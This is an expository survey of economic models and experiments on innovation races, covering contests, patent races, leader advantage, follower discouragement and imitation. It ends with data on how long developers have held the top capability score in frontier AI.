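The theorems require some luck in each battle, so they do not cover all-pay auctions, where players in an exact tie can spend the whole discounted prize, as in Konrad and Kovenock's example. They also concern expected spending, and a player's actual spending can be much higher. In *Multi-battle contests*, Konrad and Kovenock show that a player can spend far more than the prize is worth in a run of close battles, because earlier costs do not affect the decision to fight the next one. In a race to win three steps,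 one player's spending can come close to three times the prize. This happens rarely, and the players' average combined spending never exceeds the prize.

Deng and colleagues attribute the unspent part of the prize to the fact that a tug-of-war preserves every past success. Only the number of wins matters, not their order, so an early lucky win counts as much as a recent one. Each win by the leader also increases the leader's motivation relative to the follower's, which makes the leader more likely to win again. As the lead grows, the leader becomes almost certain to win the contest, even when the finish is still far away.

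A small change in the rules can weaken this effect. Suppose a player must win two battles in a row instead of getting two ahead. In a tug-of-war, a follower that wins the second battle only draws level. Under the new rule, it takes the lead, because it now needs one more win and its rival needs two. With the common rule for each battle, the two contests compare as follows:

| After one player wins the first battle | Get two ahead | Win two in a row |
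|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning the next battle | 81% | 67% |
| Its chance of winning the contest | 91% | 75% |
| Share of the prize that both players spend over the whole contest | 63% | 68% |

As the required run of wins gets longer, total spending rises toward the full value of the prize. A lead of any fixed number of wins eventually gives almost no advantage, because a single defeat erases it.

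Random interruptions have a similar effect. Suppose that after each battle in a tug-of-war, there is some chance that the players return to a level position. However small that chance is, they spend almost as much as the prize is worth if the lead needed to win is large enough. The follower has a reason to keep going because the leader is unlikely to reach that lead before the next interruption.

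Deng and colleagues compare these interruptions to changes in technology that make an established firm's advantages less useful, citing Nokia in mobile phones, Kodak in film and Blockbuster in video rental. These cases show how a large lead can disappear, but not whether the firms or their rivals spent more because they expected that to happen.

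## Races with no finishing line: does the leader pull away?

Many technologies bring a succession of prizes rather than a single patent, and the winner of each prize starts the next race from a better position. In the last chapter of his thesis, Vickers asks who tends to win these races. In one pattern, increasing dominance, the leader is more likely to win the next prize, so the gap grows. In another, action-reaction, the follower is more likely to win it, so the lead alternates.

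### One patent, two kinds of competition

Vickers considers two firms that sell the same product. The leader has lower costs than the follower, and the two firms compete for a patent on a process that is cheaper than either firm's. The race is an auction like Gilbert and Newbery's, in which the winner pays the most its rival would have bid. If the follower wins, it passes the leader immediately, and the loser keeps its old process. Each firm will bid up to the difference between its profit if it wins and its profit if its rival wins.

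Suppose the price is P = 30 − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold. The leader's unit cost is 8, the follower's is 10, and the unit cost with the new process is 6.

If the firms compete on price, the firm with the lower cost charges just under its rival's cost and takes the whole market. A leader with the patent sells 20 units at 10 and earns 80. A follower with the patent has to undercut the leader's cost of 8, so it sells 22 units and earns 44. The firm without the patent earns nothing, so the patent is worth 80 to the leader and 44 to the follower, and the leader wins it.

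If they compete on quantity, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything is sold. A firm with unit cost c, facing a rival with unit cost c′, then earns ((30 − 2c + c′)/3)². The high-cost firm still makes a profit:

| Competition | Winner of the patent | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Leader | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Price | Follower | 0 | 44 | 44 |
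| Quantity | Leader | 87.1 | 28.4 | 115.6 |
| Quantity | Follower | 44.4 | 75.1 | 119.6 |

Under quantity competition, the patent is worth 87.1 − 44.4 = 42.7 to the leader and 75.1 − 28.4 = 46.7 to the follower, so the follower wins it.

In both cases, the patent goes to the firm whose victory gives the two firms the larger joint profit. The follower outbids the leader if

(follower's profit if it wins − its profit if it loses) > (leader's profit if it wins − its profit if it loses).

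Moving the two losing profits to the opposite sides gives

follower's winning profit + leader's losing profit > leader's winning profit + follower's losing profit.

The left-hand side is the joint profit if the follower wins, and the right-hand side is the joint profit if the leader wins.

Under quantity competition, a victory for the follower retires the most expensive process, which raises joint profit. A victory for the leader keeps the price higher and moves more of the output to the cheapest process. Vickers worked out which effect is stronger. Let A be the price at which nobody buys, c the leader's cost, b the follower's cost disadvantage and s the new process's improvement on c. As long as both firms stay in the market, the follower wins if

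2(A − c) > 5b + 8s.

In the example, this inequality is 44 > 26. The leader would win if the new process cost less than 3.75, or if the follower's present cost were above 13.6. Action-reaction therefore requires modest improvements and firms that are fairly close together.

### A succession of patents

Vickers then let the firms compete for one patent after another, with a period of sales after each. If joint profit is highest when the other firm is only one patent behind, whatever the leader's cost, the follower wins every patent and the lead alternates.

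The follower's position is stronger when the firms look ahead to the next patent. Suppose a process costing 4 will follow the one costing 6, the firms compete on quantity, and they do not discount the future. Whichever firm wins the first patent will lose the second. If the follower wins the first, the former leader takes the second for 46.2. If the leader wins the first, the follower takes the second but pays 60, because the leader would gain more from pulling two patents ahead. So the firms also save 13.8 in bids if the follower wins the first race. The first patent is now worth 73.3 to the follower and 55.6 to the leader, so the follower's advantage has grown from 4 to about 18.

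Under price competition, the leader wins every patent, and a follower earns nothing while it is behind. Joint profit that rises with the gap is not enough to guarantee that the leader keeps winning. A follower that earns little while it is behind has more to gain by winning, so it bids more, and the leader has to pay more to stay in front, which could cancel the benefit of a wider gap. This does not happen under price competition, because a follower earns nothing whether it is one patent behind or several.

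In the thesis, Vickers conjectured from this contrast that keen competition in the market today may produce a single dominant firm later, while milder competition may keep two firms close. In the example with price competition, the leader's cost falls from 8 to 6 and then to 4, but its price stays at 10 because its rival never improves. With quantity competition, the price falls from 16 to 14.7 and then to 13.3. Customers would pay less under price competition even after both patents, so the example does not show that they would prefer milder competition.

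### The same destination or the same improvement

The follower's success under quantity competition depends on what the patent provides. In the example, the patent lowers either firm's cost to 6, a cut of 4 for the follower but only 2 for the leader. Suppose instead that the patent covers an addition to a firm's existing process and cuts the winner's cost by 2, whoever wins. If the leader wins, the costs are 6 and 10, as before. If the follower wins, both firms have a cost of 8, and each earns 53.8. The patent is then worth 33.3 to the leader and 25.3 to the follower, so the leader wins even though the firms compete on quantity.

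The same improvement is worth more to the leader because the leader can apply it to more units. Before the race, the leader sells 8 units and the follower sells 6. Athey and Schmutzler (1999), in *Innovation and the Emergence of Market Dominance*, find this pattern in many standard models of competition. They prove that short-sighted leaders invest more than followers under three conditions: one firm's investment makes investment less profitable for the others, an improvement is worth more to a firm that is already ahead, and improvements do not become much more expensive as a firm advances.

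The last condition often fails when every firm is working toward the same next technology, because the same research budget then advances a follower more than a leader. Athey and Schmutzler also found that their result is less reliable when firms look far ahead and can respond to one another, especially if there are more than two firms. It is most reliable when firms are short-sighted or have to commit to their plans in advance.

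### When luck affects each step

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms whose efforts make progress more likely but, unlike winning bids in an auction, don't guarantee it. They found that the gap still tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' joint payoff, which here is their joint profit minus the cost of their efforts. If a wider gap raises the joint payoff, the leader gains more from widening it than the follower loses, so the leader has more reason to work than the follower does.

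The cost of effort can favor the leader even if joint profit is the same whatever the gap between the firms. In the tug-of-war, for example, players spend most when they are level, so they are jointly better off when one pulls ahead. Firms can also be jointly better off in a position where both can stop working.

But Budd and colleagues also found in simulations that a pattern of effort can sustain itself. Costs affect which way the gap moves, and the expected movement of the gap affects how hard the firms work. In some equilibria the follower works harder than the leader, even though every other influence favors the leader.

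Leads can also grow when the firms spend the same amount. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, each of two firms has a fixed budget and chooses between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, they succeed or fail together and the gap doesn't change. A leader that is far enough ahead therefore wants to choose the same line as its rival, while the follower wants to choose the other one.

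If one line of research is slightly more promising, the leader chooses it more often than the follower does. The follower accepts a lower chance of success to differ from the leader, and on average it falls farther behind. If one line is much more promising, both firms choose it and the gap never changes.

### Drawing level or jumping ahead

In *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) asked whether the player in second place tries harder, and called this the Avis question after the car-rental company. In the model, a player can only be ahead, level or behind. The total reward is fixed, so joint profit favors neither player.

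The answer depends on whether the follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. Suppose two periods remain. At the end, a player that is ahead receives 100, and players that are level receive 50 each. In each period, the follower's chance of moving up is

0.25 + 0.08(√b − √a),

where a is the leader's spending and b is the follower's. If the players are level, each one's chance of going ahead depends on its own spending and its rival's in the same way. Without discounting, they spend the following amounts:

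| Rule | Period | Leader | Follower | Each player if level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower must draw level first | Next to last | 3.9 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Follower must draw level first | Last | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Follower jumps into the lead | Next to last | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Follower jumps into the lead | Last | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Under the first rule, a follower that draws level in the next-to-last period has to spend 16 in the last one, while a leader that keeps its lead spends only 4. The expected cost of competing in the last period discourages the follower and encourages the leader, and the follower has a 17% chance of moving up in the next-to-last period.

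If a success takes the follower straight into the lead, the next period is equally expensive wherever the players stand, so they spend the same amount in every position. The follower's chance is then 25%. Rasmusen notes that the leader keeps some of its advantage if only some successes take the follower into the lead.

Rasmusen abandoned the paper as a draft, and according to its notes, the proof for longer races is flawed. The proof that the leader exerts more effort therefore holds only for the periods just before the last.

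### Closing the whole gap at once

Economists who study growth have used both rules. In many of their models, an outsider makes each innovation and takes over the market. The incumbent does no research, because a new product would only replace profits it already earns. In Reinganum's 1985 model of successive patents, the incumbent similarly invests less than any challenger. In Vickers's version of that model, where the innovations never end and each brings the same profit, the incumbent invests nothing. An incumbent in these models has no head start in the next race, so it is not a leader in the sense used here.

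In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) assume instead that a follower has to catch up before it can pass. A single success brings the follower level with the leader, however large the gap. A leader's success moves it one step farther ahead.

This rule can favor the follower even though joint profit is higher when one firm is ahead. If the steps are very small and the firms' products differ at least a little, a follower n steps behind does about n times as much research as the leader, because one success is worth n steps to it. When the gap is three steps, the follower is about three times as likely as the leader to succeed next. If the products are identical, firms that are level earn nothing, and a follower facing very small steps does hardly any research.

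Firms generally do the most research when they are level. More competition lowers the profit of level firms, which gives them a stronger reason to get ahead. This usually speeds up progress, although firms then spend less time level. Aghion and colleagues say their qualitative results would hold if a successful follower gained a small lead instead of drawing level.

### How imitation shortens a lead

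In the same model, followers can also catch up by imitation, which closes the gap at hazard rate h even if they do no research. Aghion and colleagues give exact equations for the case where a lead cannot exceed one step, which approximates very large innovations.

Suppose a leader earns 1 a year, level firms and followers earn nothing, and the interest rate is 5%. A firm that wants a hazard rate of x from its own research pays 5x² a year. The equations then give:

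| Imitation rate h (per year) | Research rate of each level firm | Follower's research rate | Average length of a lead (years) | Share of time the firms are level | New steps per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 16% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 24% | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 54% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 85% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 95% | 0.09 |

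Imitation shortens leads, even though followers do less research of their own. It also makes a lead less valuable, so level firms do less research too. As imitation increases, progress still speeds up at first, because the firms spend more time level, when both are trying to advance the technology. Once they are level most of the time, more imitation mainly reduces the reward for getting ahead, and progress slows.

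Aghion and colleagues found the same rise and fall for most of the step sizes and degrees of competition they tried. In the exceptions, competition was nearly perfect, the steps were not very large, and even a little imitation slowed progress.

In another version of the model, catching up becomes harder as the gap grows. Leaders and level firms then do more research, because a longer lead is safer. Followers do less, and the firms are level less often.

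### Low interest rates and discouraged followers

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022), in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, model a race in which the follower can catch up only one step at a time. Cheaper borrowing normally encourages investment because it makes future profits worth more today, but they show that it can also discourage followers from investing.

Their simplest example has two firms and a maximum gap of two steps. A leader earns 1 a year, level firms earn half each, and a follower earns nothing. A firm that gets two steps ahead keeps the market forever. Research at a hazard rate of x costs ½x² a year. When the gap is one step, the solution is:

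| Interest rate | Leader's research rate | Follower's research rate | Leader's chance of taking the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.96 | 66% |
| 5% | 7.59 | 3.84 | 66% |
| 1% | 38.1 | 19.1 | 67% |

The leader works harder because one more success would end the contest. A follower that succeeds only catches up, and level firms compete so intensely that they expect to spend about half of the market's future profits on research. Joint profit is the same whatever the gap between the firms, so the leader's advantage comes entirely from this research spending.

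Liu and colleagues prove that the difference between the two research rates grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero. But the follower's rate rises too, and the odds in the table hardly change. This example is therefore weak evidence that low interest rates protect leaders.

The stronger result comes from their full model, where the gap has no maximum and technology gradually spreads from leader to follower. The follower stops investing once it is far enough behind. The leader keeps investing until it has a large enough buffer against being caught, then stops too. If the interest rate is low enough, the average follower does no research. Followers then advance only as fast as technology spreads to them, and in the long run leaders advance no faster, because they stop whenever their buffer is large enough.

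The result depends on gradual catch-up, because a follower that could always jump into the lead would avoid the expensive period of competing as equals. In the simple example, Liu and colleagues found that the leader's investment still responds more than the follower's to lower interest rates if the follower can jump ahead only some of the time. They also conclude that helping followers advance their technology works better than taxing leaders' profits or subsidizing followers' investment.

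Chikis, Goldberg and López‐Salido (2023), in *A Comment on “Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth”*, identified two mistakes in the original paper's estimates of how an economy adjusts after interest rates fall. The estimates contained an error in the time scale and left out the effect of the changing mix of industries on growth. These mistakes do not concern the paper's proof about rates close to zero.

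### Learning that feeds on itself

In all these models, a leader has to keep investing to stay in front. But if firms learn by producing, a lead can grow without any deliberate research. The leader has lower costs, so it sells more, gains more experience and lowers its costs further. Cabral cites his 1994 paper with Michael Riordan, which gives conditions under which this process leads to increasing dominance.

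The earlier example with quantity competition shows how quickly the gap can grow. When the leader's cost is 8 and the follower's is 10, they sell 8 and 6 units. With this demand curve, the difference in sales always equals the difference in costs. Suppose each unit a firm sells reduces its cost by 0.25 the following year, and neither firm changes its output to learn faster. The cost gap then grows by 25% a year, from 2 in the first year to 2.5 in the second and 3.1 in the third.

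Spillovers slow this growth. Let k be the reduction in cost from each unit of a firm's own sales, and let σ be the share of that benefit that its rival also receives. If the follower also removes a fraction d of the gap each year by copying, the gap grows at a yearly rate of

k(1 − σ) − d.

If half of what each firm learns reaches its rival, the gap in the example grows by 12.5% a year. If the follower also closes 20% of the gap each year by copying, the gap instead shrinks by 7.5% a year. The lead therefore grows only if the leader gains more from its private experience than the follower gains by copying. The same comparison applies when a technology helps produce its own successor, as AI does when it speeds up AI research.

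The lead also depends on how much is left to learn. Suppose there are no spillovers or copying, but no firm's cost can fall below 4. The leader reaches that limit after two years, when the gap is 2.9. The follower reaches it two years later, and the lead disappears.

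## What experiments and industries show

Many of the models share three predictions about effort: players work hardest when they are level, leaders spend more than followers, and followers who are far behind quit. Experimenters can test these predictions by paying people to compete and setting the prize, the cost of effort and the size of the lead. In an industry, outsiders can rarely observe any of those quantities.

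### How far behind followers give up

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 subjects in Montreal play a race much like Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, in which research involves no luck and players see each other's moves only after each round. Each subject played ten races against randomly chosen opponents. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars, and players who tied shared it. In each round, a player could do nothing, gain one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both players invested, each gained an extra point as a spillover from the other's work.

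The players started level in some races and two or four points apart in others. In half the races, both players began with eight extra points, which shortened the race. In equilibrium, level players both choose high effort. If the gap is two points or more, the follower stops and the leader continues at low effort.

As predicted, level players exerted the most effort on average, followed by leaders and then followers. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average efforts were 1.65, 1.47 and 0.84 in the longer races, and 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96 in the shorter ones. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

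But followers did not give up as soon as the theory predicts. The next table shows how often players made each choice. In equilibrium, the first column of percentages would be 100% and the other two would be zero.

| Gap in points | Follower does nothing | Follower chooses high effort | Leader chooses high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

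Followers did nothing in 65% of rounds when they were five points behind, and in more than 90% when they were six or more behind. So they did quit, but at a gap about three times as large as predicted. One reason may be that a follower could spend at most 20 cents in a round, while the prize was 5 dollars.

Experience made followers quicker to give up. Half the sessions began with the longer races and half with the shorter ones. Followers' average effort fell from the first half of a session to the second in both groups, from 1.10 to 0.95 and from 0.97 to 0.59, so the length of the races cannot explain the decline.

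In the experiment, the extra competition cost pairs who started two points apart 20% of the best possible joint payoff in the longer races and 10% in the shorter ones, although in theory a two-point head start prevents any wasteful spending. Pairs who started level in the longer races wasted 27%, less than the predicted 38%, because competition eased once one of them got ahead.

Kassab and Xie also found that, for a given gap, players invested about 0.8 more on the same scale after a round with a spillover. They concluded that spillovers encourage investment. However, a spillover occurs only when both players have just invested, so these players may have invested more because they were already competing. The two explanations are hard to separate because every race in the experiment allowed spillovers.

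### Do leaders spend more because they are ahead?

A leader might spend more because it has more to gain, which is the explanation in the theory, or because winning has made it confident. *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) describes a test that separates these explanations. In the test, 108 students at Chapman University each played 20 contests. The first player to win two rounds of a contest received 100 francs in experimental currency, worth 4 dollars in total.

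In the simplest version, a player's chance of winning a round equals its share of what the two players spend. If they are tied going into a third round, that round is worth 25 francs to each, after costs. In the second round, the winner of the first has 75 francs at stake, the difference between winning the contest now and going to a third round. The follower has only 25 at stake, so the leader should spend three times as much.

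In a second version, each round also carried a prize of 25 francs. A third version kept these round prizes but made luck more important, which leaves both players with the same amount at stake in the second round. If leaders still spent more there, confidence would be a likely reason. The equations of Mago and colleagues give the predictions in this table:

| Version | | Leader, second round | Follower, second round | Each player, third round |
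|---|---|---|---|---|
| No round prizes | Predicted | 14.1 | 4.7 | 25 |
| | Observed | 37.0 | 28.1 | 32 |
| Round prizes | Predicted | 22.0 | 13.2 | 31 |
| | Observed | 28.5 | 23.5 | 39 |
| Round prizes and more luck | Predicted | 7.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| | Observed | 24.4 | 23.3 | 25 |

Leaders spent significantly more than followers in the first two versions but not in the third. In the third round, when the score was tied, the player that had just won spent no more than its rival in any version. This is good evidence that leaders respond to what is at stake. Mago and colleagues cite a similar result from Malueg and Yates (2010), who studied tennis matches between equally skilled players.

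The evidence that effort peaks at a tie is less clear. Mago and colleagues' statistical tests show higher spending in the third round than in earlier rounds. But in the version without round prizes, leaders spent more on average in the second round than players did in the third.

The theory's main failure is that followers spent far more than predicted, about six times as much in the first version. They therefore drew level more often than expected, and only 61% of contests ended in two rounds, rather than the predicted 75%.

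People may enjoy winning each round, and that enjoyment would work like the separate prize for every step that keeps followers active in Konrad and Kovenock's race. In Mago and colleagues' equations, a pleasure worth 47 francs a round would reproduce the observed ratio between the follower's spending and the leader's in the first version. It would raise their predicted spending to about 27 and 21 francs, which is still too low. Mago and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including mistakes, a desire to earn more than the opponent and a reluctance to abandon money already spent.

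Zou and Cai, in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, found the same overspending with more players. They recruited 120 people at Virginia Tech to compete in groups of three or six. The first player to win two battles received 1,000 tokens, worth 10 dollars. When a player's chance of winning a battle equaled their share of the spending, the leader in a group of three should have spent 154 tokens in the second battle and each follower 31. The leader actually spent 300 and the followers 207.

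If two different players won the first two battles, the third player should have quit, because two rivals were now ahead. But that player spent 164 tokens on average in the third battle. The winner of the first battle still won 71% of these contests. The players spent more than they won, with an average loss of 282 tokens per contest.

### Longer races

The theory predicts behavior less well in long races. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model in a race to win ten rounds. Tied players invested more as they approached the end, as in Vickers's calculations. But investment tended to rise with progress in general, so the increase may have been unrelated to being tied.

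Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap in the way the theory predicted, and a widening gap did not leave the leader as the only competitor. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gives the theory only limited support.

Zizzo's subjects had little chance to learn, because the experiment had only two races, according to Zou and Cai's survey of the research. Mago and colleagues also object that the subjects had limited budgets, so they had to decide how to spread their money over the race as well as how to respond to the gap. Klumpp showed that a fixed budget can remove the discouragement effect if the money has no other use. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of a model in which players can spend as much as they like, but its subjects may resemble start-ups with fixed funding.

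Deck and Sheremeta (2018), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, tested a tug-of-war in which the higher bidder wins each battle. In Konrad and Kovenock's theory, players who start level compete only in the first battle, after which the loser gives up. Subjects often bid less than predicted in that battle and more than predicted in later ones, and their bids tended to rise as the contest went on.

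Deck and Sheremeta also compared three changes that should reduce bidding by the same amount. Konrad and Kovenock's model shows why they are equivalent. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100, a 10% loss of value each round and a winning margin of two steps, winning the first step was worth 81. Any of the following changes would reduce that to 72.9:

- requiring a lead of three steps;
- cutting the prize to 90;
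- increasing the loss of value to about 14.6% a round.

In the experiment, extending the winning margin reduced bids the most, and by more than the theory predicts. Perhaps people find it easier to picture an extra battle than to work out the effect of a smaller prize or a higher discount rate.

Longer contests support some of the theory's broader predictions. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment on step-by-step innovation by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018). The experimenters varied how much of a monopoly's profit firms could share when they were level. When competition was stronger, level firms invested more in research and followers invested less. Both results fit the step-by-step model by Aghion, Harris and colleagues.

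Kassab and Xie also describe a 2010 experiment by Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo on races with a succession of prizes. Changing the costs and prizes affected the subjects' behavior less than the standard equilibrium predicts. The results fitted much better with a version of the theory in which players make mistakes, but make expensive ones less often.

### Some followers quit and others fight

An average can hide large differences between followers. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 96 students in Zurich competed in pairs over two periods. In one version, the player with the better total performance won a single prize of 30 Swiss francs. A player's performance in each period was their effort, from 0 to 55, plus a random number. Before the second period, both players saw the gap between their performances.

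Unlike in Vickers's races, the leader and the follower should make the same effort in the second period. Extra effort matters only if the final totals are close, which is equally likely from either player's point of view. That effort should fall as the gap grows. The table compares this prediction with estimates based on the experiment, for players who made an average effort in the first period:

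| Gap after the first period | Predicted effort, both players | Leader's estimated effort | Follower's estimated effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 38 | 39 |
| 40 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| 80 | 6 | 23 | 17 |

Effort was highest when the players were level, but it fell more slowly than predicted as the gap grew. Followers cut their effort more than leaders did, which the model does not predict.

Few followers behaved like the average follower. In the second period, 24% of them made no effort and 23% made the maximum effort. Among the half who were farther behind, about 40% made no effort and slightly less than 20% made the maximum effort. Among the half who were closer, fewer than 10% made no effort and about 30% made the maximum effort.

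Klein and Schmutzler suggest that followers believed only a very high effort could still win, so those who cared enough about winning made that effort and the others quit. The limit of 55 may have made followers as a group look more discouraged than they were, because more followers than leaders reached it and some might have gone higher. A leader that observed only followers' average effort would expect its rival to slow down a little, when the rival might actually stop or go as fast as it could.

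A second version offered a separate prize in each period, so losing the first period brought no disadvantage in the second. In the second period, losers worked harder than winners who had made the same effort in the first. Losers exceeded the predicted effort of 22.7 by 10.9 on average, compared with 4.9 for winners. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect. It did not appear in Mago and colleagues' third version, where the winner and loser of the first round also had the same amount at stake. Still, the revenge effect suggests that losing does not by itself discourage people, and that followers slow down when the loss makes it harder to win later.

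A split between quitting and fighting also appears when one player moves first. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista studied contests in which the second player sees how much the first has invested, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total investment. If the first player values the prize at least twice as much as the second, it should invest as much as the prize is worth to the second player, who should then invest nothing. For example, a first player that values the prize at 800 should invest 300 to deter a rival that values it at 300.

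First players invested about half of their own valuation on average. Second players often dropped out, matched the first player's investment or slightly exceeded it, whatever the prize was worth to them. Brookins and colleagues also cite an experiment by Weimann, Yang and Vogt (2000) in which the first player could profitably deter the second. Some first players invested very aggressively and others very little. Second players invested either nothing or so much that both players could expect to lose money.

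### Disk drives

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) examines which firms innovated in the hard disk industry, where firms could be compared by how much data their drives stored in a given area. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when many new firms were entering, two cases in which strategic rivalry probably mattered less.

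Later research on storage density also found that the leader in one year was less likely than the firms just behind it to innovate the next year. Firms far behind stayed in the industry longer than one would expect in a winner-take-all race.

These findings resemble action-reaction and count against the prediction that leaders outspend followers. But they concern innovations rather than spending, and the timing of releases could explain them more simply. A firm may have become the leader because it had just released a new drive, and its next one might not be due for some time. A rival about to release its own drive would then look like a follower that was trying harder.

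Lerner considered the results consistent with Reinganum's model, in which an established firm has less to gain from a new product because the product would replace the firm's existing profits. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) measured this effect among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had a large cost advantage over newcomers and a strong incentive to preempt them, but they still adopted new technology later. Igami estimated that lost sales of their existing products explain at least 51% of the delay.

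Igami's results suggest that the preemptive incentive in Gilbert and Newbery's auction is real but that other incentives can outweigh it. However, Igami compares established firms with newcomers, and a newcomer is not always behind in technology.

Which firm leads may also depend on the age of the technology. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* tests a racing model on the same industry from 1977 to 1997. In the model, small firms sell their own products when they pioneer a new generation of drives or improve a young one, but license their improvements once the generation is mature. Leadership in mature generations persists, and the data support the model. If mature products advance mainly through small improvements, this persistence fits Vickers's result that a lead is safer when the steps are smaller.

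### Drug research

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined whether firms react to their rivals' spending at all in *Racing to Invest?*, their 1994 study of drug discovery. They used internal records of research programs at large pharmaceutical companies. Once they allowed for scientific opportunities that affected the whole industry, they found only a weak relationship between one firm's investment and another's.

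That adjustment matters because firms can appear to race when they are not responding to each other. If biologists discover how a disease works, several companies may start looking for a treatment in the same year. Their spending would rise together even if none of them knew what the others were doing.

Rivals can matter even when companies react only weakly to them. Schroth and Szalay found that a drug company is less likely to win a patent when its rivals have more money, which could be true even if every company followed a fixed plan. The discouragement effect, however, requires companies to notice that they are behind and change their plans. Drug companies may lack the information to do so, or may continue because a research program can produce something useful even if a rival finishes first.

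### Followers that never appear in the data

Epsilon-preemption is particularly hard to test in industry studies because a follower that never starts a project leaves no data. When other followers quit, those that remain are likely to be the ones with the best reasons to continue, which can make followers in general seem more determined than they are. Lerner adjusted for firms entering and leaving the industry, but such adjustments can't account for projects that firms considered and never began.

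The lead is also hard to measure, because a drive's storage density becomes public only when the firm announces or releases the drive. A company that seems to be a year behind may have a better product in its laboratory. Its high spending would then look like a follower's determination to catch up, even though the company is ahead.

Experiments avoid these problems and provide the best evidence for the discouragement effect. Followers in short contests reduce their effort when they have less to gain, and most eventually quit if they can see that they are far behind. The evidence for the exact thresholds is much weaker, since followers in Kassab and Xie's races kept competing at gaps where the model predicts they would stop. Higher stakes and more experience might bring behavior closer to the theory, but companies also have motives that students in a laboratory lack, such as a manager's concern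 for reputation or the hope of using the research elsewhere.

These experiments did not test several of the theoretical results that matter most for small leads. Kassab and Xie's players never started one point apart, the only gap at which a follower in their model should sometimes fight. None of the experiments varied the information lag to see whether faster news of a rival's progress makes followers quit sooner, or divided the same race into smaller steps, which should make a given lead safer. Kassab and Xie suggest future work on private information about a rival. A simple first step would be to run their race with players seeing each other's scores only every third round.

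## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted

Outsiders can tell who is ahead in frontier AI more easily than in most industries, because developers release new models every few weeks and independent testers score them soon afterwards. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

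### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, the longest lead on record. OpenAI's o1 had the second longest, at just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. From then until July 2026, the leader changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. New models now take the lead more often, with smaller improvements over the previous leader.

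These figures treat each model as a separate player, so OpenAI loses the lead whenever it replaces its own best model. In a race between companies, it makes more sense to ask how long each company kept the top score. The next table works this out from release dates and index scores, counting only models that the public could use:

| Developer with the top public score | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
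| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 70 |
| Google | February 19, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 96 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 30 |
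| OpenAI | July 9, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 54 |
| Anthropic | September 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 2 |
| OpenAI (tied with Anthropic by late October) | September 3, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 67 |

Over the whole period, OpenAI had the top public score, alone or tied, 88% of the time. Its longest run, in 2025, lasted seven months and covered four successive models. The lead changed hands often but usually went back to OpenAI.

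The margins were small, though. From December 2025 to June 2026, each new leader beat the previous one by less than two points, while the uncertainty range around a score was about ten points wide. Scores also change as new test results arrive. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but by May 2026 the data had the Pro version of GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. With the earlier scores, Google would have led until February, and OpenAI's share of the period would have fallen to 81%.

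The leaders were especially close in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. By October 23, three companies were within three points of each other. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

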